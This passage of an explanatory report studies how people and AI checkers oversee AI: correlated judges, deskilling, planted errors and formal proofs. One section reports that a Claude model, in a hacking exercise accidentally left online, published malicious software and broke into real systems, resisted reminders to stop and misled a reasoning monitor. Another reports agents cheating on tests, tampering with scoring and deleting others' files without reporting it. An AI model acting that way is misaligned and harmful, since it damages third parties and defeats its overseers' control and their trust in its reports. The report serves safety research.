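The middle rows use measured correlations between AI judges, though these cover every kind of wrong judgement, not only missed errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, and a higher one among the most accurate.

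The figure of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another. A standard formula estimates how many independent votes a panel of *k* correlated judges is worth:

*k*/[1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

Nine AI judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.39 provide about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all fail on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. However, Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and included many sentences on which people disagree, so some of the answers counted as errors were defensible readings.

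Other results are more encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. The errors may still have been correlated. If overlap means the errors two checkers share as a fraction of all errors made by either, independent checkers that are each wrong on 20% of cases would overlap by only 11%.

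A second model can still find errors that the first one misses. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text. Two reviews by the model that wrote the pieces found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. The different model may simply have been a better reviewer, and Song could not fully verify the records of the first model's reviews.

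A checker may also be prone to the same errors as the AI whose work it checks. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) similarly found, across 18 models, that judges tended to approve too much when their errors were closely related to those of the models they judged.

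### Mistaking luck for safety

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 despite known problems with the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Hot gas had damaged seals on several earlier flights, contrary to the designers' intentions. Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable, until engineers and managers treated it as a normal part of flying. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. In her account, people changed their idea of an acceptable risk in small steps that each seemed reasonable at the time, without knowingly breaking the rules.

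The shuttle had flown 24 times before the disaster. If every launch had a 4% chance of disaster, 24 launches in a row would still succeed about 38% of the time. As a rule of thumb, after *n* attempts without an accident, the true accident rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. An agent that has done 1,000 tasks without deleting anything important could therefore still delete something important as often as once in about 330 tasks. At that rate, a firm that gave it 100,000 tasks a year might lose important data about 300 times a year.

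As the cost formula showed, a firm that has measured a system's accuracy may have good reason to stop checking it. Relaxing safeguards is more dangerous when managers count only disasters and ignore near misses. For example, an agent may try to delete a database and fail because it lacks permission. Since no damage was recorded, a manager may decide that the agent has earned wider permissions, and so remove the restriction that prevented the damage.

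There is little direct evidence of how often this happens with AI. Experienced users of Claude Code give it more freedom, perhaps because they have learned when it needs supervision, or perhaps because they are getting used to a risk that hasn't hurt them yet.

### Losing the skill to take over

Bainbridge warned in 1983 that people who only watch a machine lose the skill to take over from it. The best-known evidence on whether current AI has this effect comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible adenomas on the screen.

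Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced this software in late 2021. Doctors then used it for some colonoscopies but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reports that doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of the 648 after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The estimated drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

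Because the study compared two periods, something other than AI may have caused the drop. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have been more tired or rushed. He also doubts that doctors with almost three decades of experience could lose their skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. Zhou adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

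The patients also differed between the two periods, but the later group included more men, who have adenomas more often. That should have raised the detection rate. The researchers told The Hospitalist that the drop in detection appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, suggest that doctors may move their attention to other parts of the job when AI reliably does one part. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when AI is absent or wrong. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as a source of hypotheses, not firm conclusions.

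*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Three of the six did worse afterwards than before, and three did better. The result is precise enough that a lasting loss as large as the one in the Polish study is unlikely among these doctors, although the two studies counted different growths.

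The studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. Even a temporary effect could matter, because when software suddenly fails, its users have to take over that day, before any lost habits return. If one supplier's system fails in many hospitals at once, all of them will rely on doctors who are out of practice.

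There is less evidence about junior staff. The seven less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial found polyps in 31.9% of colonoscopies before AI and 39.5% with it. After they stopped using it, the rate was 36.3%, about the same as at the start once adjusted for differences between patients. The AI helped while they used it, but they did not seem to learn anything lasting from it. Two of the seven did fewer than 20 colonoscopies in the final phase, so the trial could have missed a modest gain or loss. The doctors were also still gaining experience, which could have hidden some harm from the AI.

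Programmers may learn less when AI does part of the work. In a 2026 experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 52 mostly junior programmers did tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz about the library afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The experiment covered a single short session, so it is only weak evidence of how people develop over years at work.

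### Agents with real access

The harm from errors depends on how serious they are as well as how often they happen. Suppose one agent makes a $50 mistake once in 100 tasks, and another makes a $5 million mistake once in 100,000. The second agent makes far fewer mistakes, but they cost an average of $50 per task, compared with 50 cents for the first. A trial of 20,000 tasks would probably not reveal the problem, because the second agent has an 82% chance of completing them all without a mistake.

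In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking exercises. In each exercise, the model's task was to find a secret on a fictional company's computers. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left it connected.

Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that worried Anthropic most. It planned to publish a malicious software package where the fictional company would install it. To register an account, it tried many email providers, searched for a phone number and briefly looked for money to buy one. It eventually published the package on PyPI, the public site that most Python software comes from, and 15 outside machines installed it. The model then used a password leaked from one of them to enter a real security company's database.

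Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the evidence from the incident, one piece at a time, and the copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. Adding more hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention the possibility but did not clearly change its actions. It gave up its original route only when a message stated outright that the site was real.

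The model also seemed to become harder to stop as it worked. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident and inserted a reminder to stay within the exercise, the model stopped immediately 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read. If it had taken three more actions after the reminder, it stopped only 40% of the time. A warning at the start of a job lasting many hours may therefore have little effect by the end.

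One of Anthropic's AI monitors, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed this incident because it accepted the model's mistaken conclusion that the surroundings were simulated. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour in Anthropic's tests.

These incidents look extremely rare or quite common depending on which runs are counted. They involved seven runs, and Anthropic found no others as serious in a search of about 481 million records, a rate of about one in 69 million. But most of the runs searched gave the model no opportunity to do anything similar. When Anthropic recreated a hacking exercise that the model could solve only by going outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, and only after saying that their surroundings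 were simulated. That was true in this case, so they could behave better on real systems.

Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to attack a computer and extra safeguards are on. Agents do break rules in less dramatic ways during ordinary tasks, at rates that vary widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of its safety tests, measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

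Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary to finish a task. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. The scenarios are deliberate tests, so the rates don't measure how often agents cheat at work. But the rates differ so much between models that a firm's choice of model could matter more than many of its other precautions.

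### Random errors and wrong goals

An error rate doesn't show whether a system fails at random or in the same way every time. Suppose the right dose of a drug is 100 milligrams. One system always recommends 110, while another recommends 90 or 110 with equal probability. Both are always wrong by 10 milligrams, so their average squared error is 100. Statisticians split this error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

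Bias is the distance between a system's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter. The first system's error is all bias, and the second's is all variance. Averaging ten independent answers from the second system would cut the variance from 100 to 10, but averaging the first system's answers would still give 110. Comparing several runs of a system can therefore expose random errors, but a systematic error repeats in every run, so the agreement will be falsely reassuring.

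*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) used this distinction to ask how advanced AI is likely to fail. A system that consistently pursues the wrong goal has high bias, while a "hot mess", whose failures serve no goal, has high variance. The researchers gave models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini the same questions and programming tasks repeatedly, usually at least 30 times. Variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned for longer or took more actions.

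Larger models in one family made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

The study tested models from 2025, mostly on tasks with known right answers. The researchers believed that developers had trained the models towards the right goal for these tasks. If developers reward the wrong thing, the researchers expect bias to dominate. For example, a model rewarded for passing tests may learn to cheat on them. Gray Swan measures this kind of behaviour.

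Anthropic's incidents included both random and systematic failures. An internal research model stopped its attack when it identified its target as real, but it carried on in most replays, so its restraint was partly luck. Mythos 5 was more systematic and looked for another route when one failed. A safeguard that blocks only one route is less useful against such a system than against random errors, which don't work around obstacles. Even so, Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide what the model had done.

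Average scores can hide these differences. Gemini 4 Neon's rate of 8.0% could mean that it cheats in 8% of runs in every scenario, or that it always cheats in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others. In the second case, a firm that mostly does tasks like those in the two scenarios would see it cheat most of the time.

### Why small failures may not grow

Small failures can also make large ones less likely, because people learn from them. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn other airlines. In 1976, the United States set up a confidential system, run by NASA, for reporting such incidents. People who reported their own unintentional mistakes received some protection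 from punishment.

Flying has since become much safer. Arnold Barnett of MIT calculated that a passenger's worldwide risk of dying on a flight fell from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to about 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Better engines, navigation and collision warnings also contributed, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from incident reports.

AI developers have begun to do something similar. Anthropic described the first incidents publicly in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and encouraged other developers to search their own records. The company then added tests for the same behaviour, tightened its monitoring and gave METR access to investigate. Newer models took harmful actions less often in the recreated exercise. This may be partly due to changes in training, although Anthropic could not find a single cause of the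 original behaviour.

Separate failures also do not always combine. Four independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together only once in 10,000 cases. In the Mythos 5 incident, the exercise was connected to the internet and Anthropic had switched off some safeguards for the test, but other protections worked. PyPI removed the package within an hour, and Anthropic believes all 15 machines that installed it belonged to security companies examining new packages in isolated environments.

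However, safeguards are rarely fully independent, and a single cause can weaken several of them. A firm facing a deadline may give an agent wider permissions, cut the time for human review and rely on an AI checker that shares the agent's blind spots. Earlier warnings also may not prevent a worse failure. Anthropic had already reported milder forms of recklessness in its models, such as searching for users' passwords, but its tests before release did not reveal how reckless Mythos 5 would be.

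People can learn from small failures only if they notice them. Chatbot users often don't know when they have had a narrow escape, whereas pilots usually do. According to The Decoder, Britain's AI Security Institute warns that more capable models could find ways of cheating that are harder to detect and do more harm, even if they cheat no more often. If developers correct only the cheating they detect, the measured rate of cheating could keep falling while the most serious cases go unnoticed.

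## What makes human checking of AI more effective?

The best-supported way to improve human checking is to concentrate it on the cases that the AI is most likely to get wrong. Attempts to make people more alert have had mixed results, and some increased false alarms as well as detection. A remedy can raise the detection rate, reduce the effort each check takes, or limit the damage from errors that people miss. The last of these helps even if reviewers are no more attentive than before.

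### Planting known errors

Many countries require airports to test their baggage screeners with *threat image projection*. The X-ray machine occasionally adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, and the screener learns immediately whether they caught it. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard have to take more training.

Planted targets may also help people find real ones. In the first experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the 250 real displays contained a T. When the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, many or all of which contained a T, the students found more Ts in the real displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. In a later experiment, students looked for either a T or an O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how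 often it appeared in the planted displays. A firm that plants only wrong dates in its AI's reports may therefore do little to help reviewers notice wrong prices.

Chen and Howe (2016) had less success in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Australian clinics have two radiologists read each mammogram, and Chen and Howe tested whether one reader would do better if many planted tumours kept them alert. Volunteers searched simplified images, 4% of which contained a target, or 44% once planted images were added. In the more realistic of the two experiments, volunteers who saw the planted images found more targets than pairs of readers did, but they also raised more false alarms. They had become more willing to say "yes" but had not clearly improved at telling targets from harmless spots. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

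Wolfe's team had a similar result with baggage images. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the team tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, including having two people search together. Detection rose only when searchers were given bursts of frequent targets with feedback, but false alarms rose too. Later studies of professional baggage screeners and of laboratory staff who check cervical samples found that such bursts did improve accuracy, so the benefit seems to depend on the task.

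Planted errors also let a firm estimate how many real errors its reviewers miss. Suppose a firm plants 100 errors in its AI's output, and reviewers catch 60 of them along with 120 real errors. If real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, reviewers caught about 60% of the real errors too, so the AI made about 200 and reviewers missed about 80. Before the output reaches a customer, the firm has to remove any planted errors that reviewers missed.

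This estimate is too optimistic if the planted errors are too obvious. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts caught 44% of the wrong ratings that the researchers had planted. They caught 55% of the ratings that were four points off, but only 29% of those two points off. They objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If an AI system were wrong in 50 cases out of 1,000, reviewers like these would catch 22 errors and raise 95 false alarms. The firm would have to pay someone to sort the real errors from the false alarms.

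People may also learn to recognise the planted test items. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, screeners said that some projected images look artificial or show a weapon where no terrorist would put it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that artificial-looking images could make the method less effective.

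### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People who have already reached a conclusion can compare it with the AI's answer. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. As a group, they accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a firm that let its staff choose the design would probably lose the benefit.

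Judging first does not fully protect people from bad advice. The physicians in the dermatology trial judged first, and the AI's advice still led them to abandon some correct answers. Judging first can also make people ignore good advice. The experts in *EduPanel* changed 21% of their ratings when the AI's rating was wrong and 17% when it was right, so they mostly kept their first opinion either way.

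The main drawback of judging before seeing the AI's answer is cost. If a person does the whole task first, the firm pays for both the human work and the AI, and saves no labour. This approach therefore suits work where the firm wants a second opinion, such as a difficult diagnosis, more than work it hoped to do faster. It should also help people catch what the AI leaves out, since a doctor who has drafted a treatment plan is more likely to notice that the AI's plan lacks a test.

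### Explanations

Developers often add explanations to help users judge an AI's answer, but in 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. The citations in the dermatology trial seem to have had a similar effect.

Explanations can help when they make an answer much easier to check. In experiments that Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues published in 2023, 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI when the maze was hard to solve but the explanation was easy to follow. A person can trace a marked route to see whether it goes through a wall. An explanation of why a patient probably has a certain disease is much harder to test, and a reader may judge it by how well it is written.

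### Leaving confident cases to the AI

Showing people how confident the AI is helps them, but often less than letting the AI decide the easy cases alone. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with statements drawn from Wikipedia, some of them false. OpenAI's GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers adjusted its estimates so that, for example, 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance to win $20.

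In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the AI's probability for every statement. When it was close to 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so they added useful information. When the AI was confident, they would have done better to accept its answer. The best policy was for the AI to decide alone when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and to leave the rest to people. This is a form of reject option, with thresholds based on people's measured accuracy. The researchers then tested five policies on 2,000 new participants. The table shows four of them, along with the accuracy of the AI alone.

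| Who decides | Do people see the AI's probability? | Accuracy | Average human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | No | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People | Yes | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI | – | 73.3% | 0 seconds |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | No | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | Yes | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about and giving people the rest was more accurate than leaving every case to either one, and it took less than half as much human time as having people decide everything. Showing people the AI's probability for their share of the cases made almost no difference. If the law requires a person to make every decision, showing the probability is worthwhile, and a three-level signal worked as well as an exact figure.

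Unlike many of the doctors described earlier, these participants relied on the AI too little, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. 29% of the statements they rated as definitely false were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. A general warning to be more sceptical of AI could therefore have made them less accurate.

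Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes an earlier study of radiologists, also led by Agarwal, that made a similar recommendation. Unless radiologists could learn to combine the AI's information correctly with their own, cases should usually go to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

As AI improves, people have less to add. In August 2026, the researchers estimated how accurate decisions would be with GPT-5.6 Sol and web access, assuming that people responded to its probabilities as they had in 2024. The AI alone would be right 86.4% of the time. Giving people the 13.9% of statements it was least sure about would raise this to 86.7%, while having people decide everything with its help would lower it to 83.0%. The true gap between people and the AI is uncertain, partly because the researchers checked 20 apparent AI errors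 and found that the answer key was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them.

The policy maximises the number of correct answers and treats every error as equally bad. It lets the AI decide a case with a 30% chance of error if people would do no better. A hospital might still want a person involved, because that person could order another test instead of choosing between two answers. The policy also depends on reliable confidence scores, which AI agents often lack on open-ended work.

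### Spending a fixed review budget

Concentrating review also frees time to examine hard cases more closely. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, studied photographs of the eye that doctors use to detect damage from diabetes. Individual doctors were wrong on about 5.5% of the photographs and the algorithm on about 4%. They then gave the algorithm the cases it was likely to get right and spread the doctors' saved effort over the rest, so some photographs got several opinions. This reduced the error rate to about 3.5%.

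The algorithm did much better on some cases than on others, which its average did not show. Using a separate program that predicted errors, Raghu and colleagues could identify a group containing 44% of the photographs on which the algorithm made no mistakes. Doctors were less likely to be wrong than the algorithm on only about 5% of the photographs. The study used diagnoses doctors had already made, so it did not test how doctors would behave if they saw only hard cases all day.

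In an invented example, an AI system produces 10,000 outputs a month, and staff have time to check 2,000. The system marks 2,000 outputs as doubtful, and 20% of those are wrong. Of the other 8,000, 1% are wrong, which makes 480 errors in total. Reviewers catch 70% of the errors in the outputs they check.

| How the firm uses its 2,000 checks | Doubtful outputs checked | Confident outputs checked | Errors caught | Residual errors |
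|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 400 | 1,600 | 67 | 413 |
| All on doubtful outputs | 2,000 | 0 | 280 | 200 |
| Mostly on doubtful outputs | 1,800 | 200 | 253 | 227 |

Concentrating the checks on doubtful outputs cuts the number of errors left after review by more than half without adding any checks. The gain could be larger in practice, because reviewers would find an error in one in five outputs instead of about one in 20, and people miss fewer targets when targets are common. But if the doubtful outputs were no more likely to be wrong than the others, the first two plans would catch the same number of errors.

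The firm should also consider how much harm each error does. A check is 20 times as likely to find an error in a doubtful output as in a confident one, so checking confident outputs makes sense only if their errors do more than 20 times as much harm. The third plan leaves 27 more errors than the second, but it gives the firm some warning if the system starts making more errors in its confident outputs. If that error rate rose from 1% to 5%, reviewers would find about seven errors in their sample of 200 instead of one or two.

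Firms often don't know in advance which kinds of work their AI does badly. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, designed a method that learns this as people check. It aims to estimate averages accurately, such as customers' opinion of a product, and uses people's answers to correct the AI's predictions. If a firm knew how unpredictable each task's answers were after this correction, it would divide the human answers among tasks in proportion to

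√(*wA*/*c*)

where *w* is the importance of the task, *A* is the variance that the AI leaves unexplained, and *c* is the cost of one human answer. A task with four times the unexplained variance gets twice as many human answers, because each extra answer adds less than the one before.

In a simulation, the method matched the accuracy of an even split with up to 22.7% fewer human answers. With real data from a 68-question survey, it saved at most 4.5%. The saving was greater when tasks differed more in importance, cost and difficulty, so a firm with similar tasks gains little from a complicated system for dividing its checks. Ye and colleagues measured errors in averages, so their figures can't be used to predict how many individual mistakes a reviewer would catch.

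### Pay, grades and workload

Paying reviewers for every error they report encourages false alarms. If an uncaught error costs $500 and redoing a task costs $60, as before, a firm wants a reviewer to reject any output with more than a 12% chance of being wrong. To match that threshold, a reviewer who earns $5 for rejecting a wrong output should lose about 68 cents for rejecting a right one. With no penalty, they would earn most by rejecting everything, and with a $5 penalty they would approve any output more likely to be right than wrong.

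The firm can apply such a scheme only where it knows the right answer, as it does with planted errors. It also needs many planted errors to grade one person fairly. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20, the measured detection rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%.

There is little direct evidence that paying people for each error they catch leaves fewer errors uncaught. In the picture-recognition experiment described earlier, bonuses for independent work changed how people worked but hardly changed their accuracy. In the model by Huang and colleagues, stronger incentives can backfire because workers change both how much they delegate and how carefully they check.

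Limits on workload have a clearer purpose but little evidence to support them. European Union rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of examining X-ray images at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* says researchers know little about how performance changes over time. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, describes a study in which screeners did worse after ten minutes if their workload was high.

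A limit on each reviewer's workload can also leave more output unchecked. If a firm halves the number of reports its staff check, they must more than double the share of errors they catch in those reports to catch more errors overall. Otherwise the firm needs to hire more reviewers or produce fewer reports.

### Would a less reliable AI keep people attentive?

An organisation might do better with a worse AI if a better one would make its staff try less hard. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) show how this could happen in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, an organisation must choose among several projects. The AI finds the best one with probability *E*. A worker can also look for a good project, and is more likely to find one by putting in more effort. If the AI has the final say, the worker's project matters only when the AI finds nothing,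 so the worker tries less hard as *E* rises.

With one simple assumption about the cost of effort, the worker finds a project with probability 1 − *E*. Suppose the worker's favourite project is worth 80% as much to the organisation as the best one. On average, the organisation then gets this share of the best possible result:

*E* + 0.8(1 − *E*)²

| Chance that the AI finds the best project | Chance that the worker finds a project | Organisation's average result |
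|---|---|---|
| 0% (no AI) | 100% | 80% |
| 25% | 75% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 75% | 25% | 80% |
| 90% | 10% | 91% |

In this example, an AI that succeeds less than 75% of the time makes the organisation worse off, even if the AI is free. The organisation would prefer an AI that succeeds 90% of the time to no AI, and no AI to one that succeeds half the time.

Athey and colleagues describe two ways an organisation could make the worker try harder. It could choose an "unreliable AI", which performs below what is technically possible. Or it could leave the decision to the worker and choose an "antagonistic AI", whose suggestions the worker dislikes enough to look for something better.

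The result depends heavily on how much less people try when the AI improves. Dell'Acqua's recruiters fit the model, since they judged applicants less accurately with the better AI. In the fact-checking experiment, people also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was completely unsure, but the benefit of the information outweighed the lost effort. Agarwal and colleagues therefore found no reason to hide or blur the AI's probability.

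The basic model also leaves out the main danger of partial reliability, which is that the AI recommends a bad project. In the model, the AI either finds the best project or finds nothing. If an organisation deliberately made a real system worse, the system would also give more wrong answers, and inattentive staff would pass some of them on to customers. Planting errors that the organisation can remove is a safer way to keep staff attentive.

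### Designs that need less vigilance

A firm can also reduce the harm from missed errors by making them reversible. If an agent moves files to a bin that keeps them for 30 days instead of deleting them, someone who notices a mistake within that time can undo it. Suppose an uncaught error costs $500, but staff can reverse half of these errors for $20 each. The average loss falls to $260, even though reviewers catch no more errors. This works only if someone notices in time. The people whom Michigan's computer wrongly accused of fraud often didn't see the notices, so being able to appeal before a deadline did not protect them.

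Restricted permissions can prevent some errors from doing damage. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish access control, which limits the data an agent can read, from "action control", which limits what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do. A customer-service agent might be able to refund up to $50 but be blocked from refunding more without an employee's approval. A firm that requires approval only for expensive or irreversible actions also sends its staff fewer requests, which should reduce approval fatigue. But the firm has to test the restrictions, because Anthropic's models reached real systems during exercises that were supposed to have no internet access.

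Automatic tests don't depend on a person staying alert, but they help catch only the errors they cover. A second AI model can check for more kinds of errors, but it may miss the same errors as the first.

### Formal proof

A formal proof can cover every input of a certain kind, not just the particular inputs tried in a test. Someone first writes a *specification*, a precise mathematical statement of what the program must or must not do. A person or an AI then writes a proof that the program meets it, and a separate program, the proof checker, verifies each step and rejects the proof if any step is wrong. Checking takes people much less work because they don't have to trust the AI or read the whole proof.

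Until recently, formal verification was too expensive for most software. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Claude sometimes had to fix bugs before it could complete a proof.

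A proof covers only what its specification states. For example, one proof about a library for RISC-V, a family of computer chips, shows that certain test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. These programs are single-threaded, meaning they do one thing at a time. The proof doesn't cover larger inputs, programs that do several things at once, or other software that uses the library differently. The library could also give a wrong answer without crashing. And a proof about a program's code usually assumes that the chip and other software the program relies on work correctly.

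People still have to check that the specification matches what they want. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that sorts a list of names, but specifies only that the output must be in alphabetical order. A function that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the checker would accept a proof that it does. The programmer also has to specify that the output contains the same names as the input. Reading these two statements takes much less time than reading thousands of lines of code, but the reader can still fail to notice that a requirement is missing.

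Much of the work people give to AI has no specification of this kind. A hospital could prove that its scheduling software never books two operations in the same room at the same time. It can't prove that a treatment plan is good, because doctors can't define a good plan precisely enough for a computer to check.
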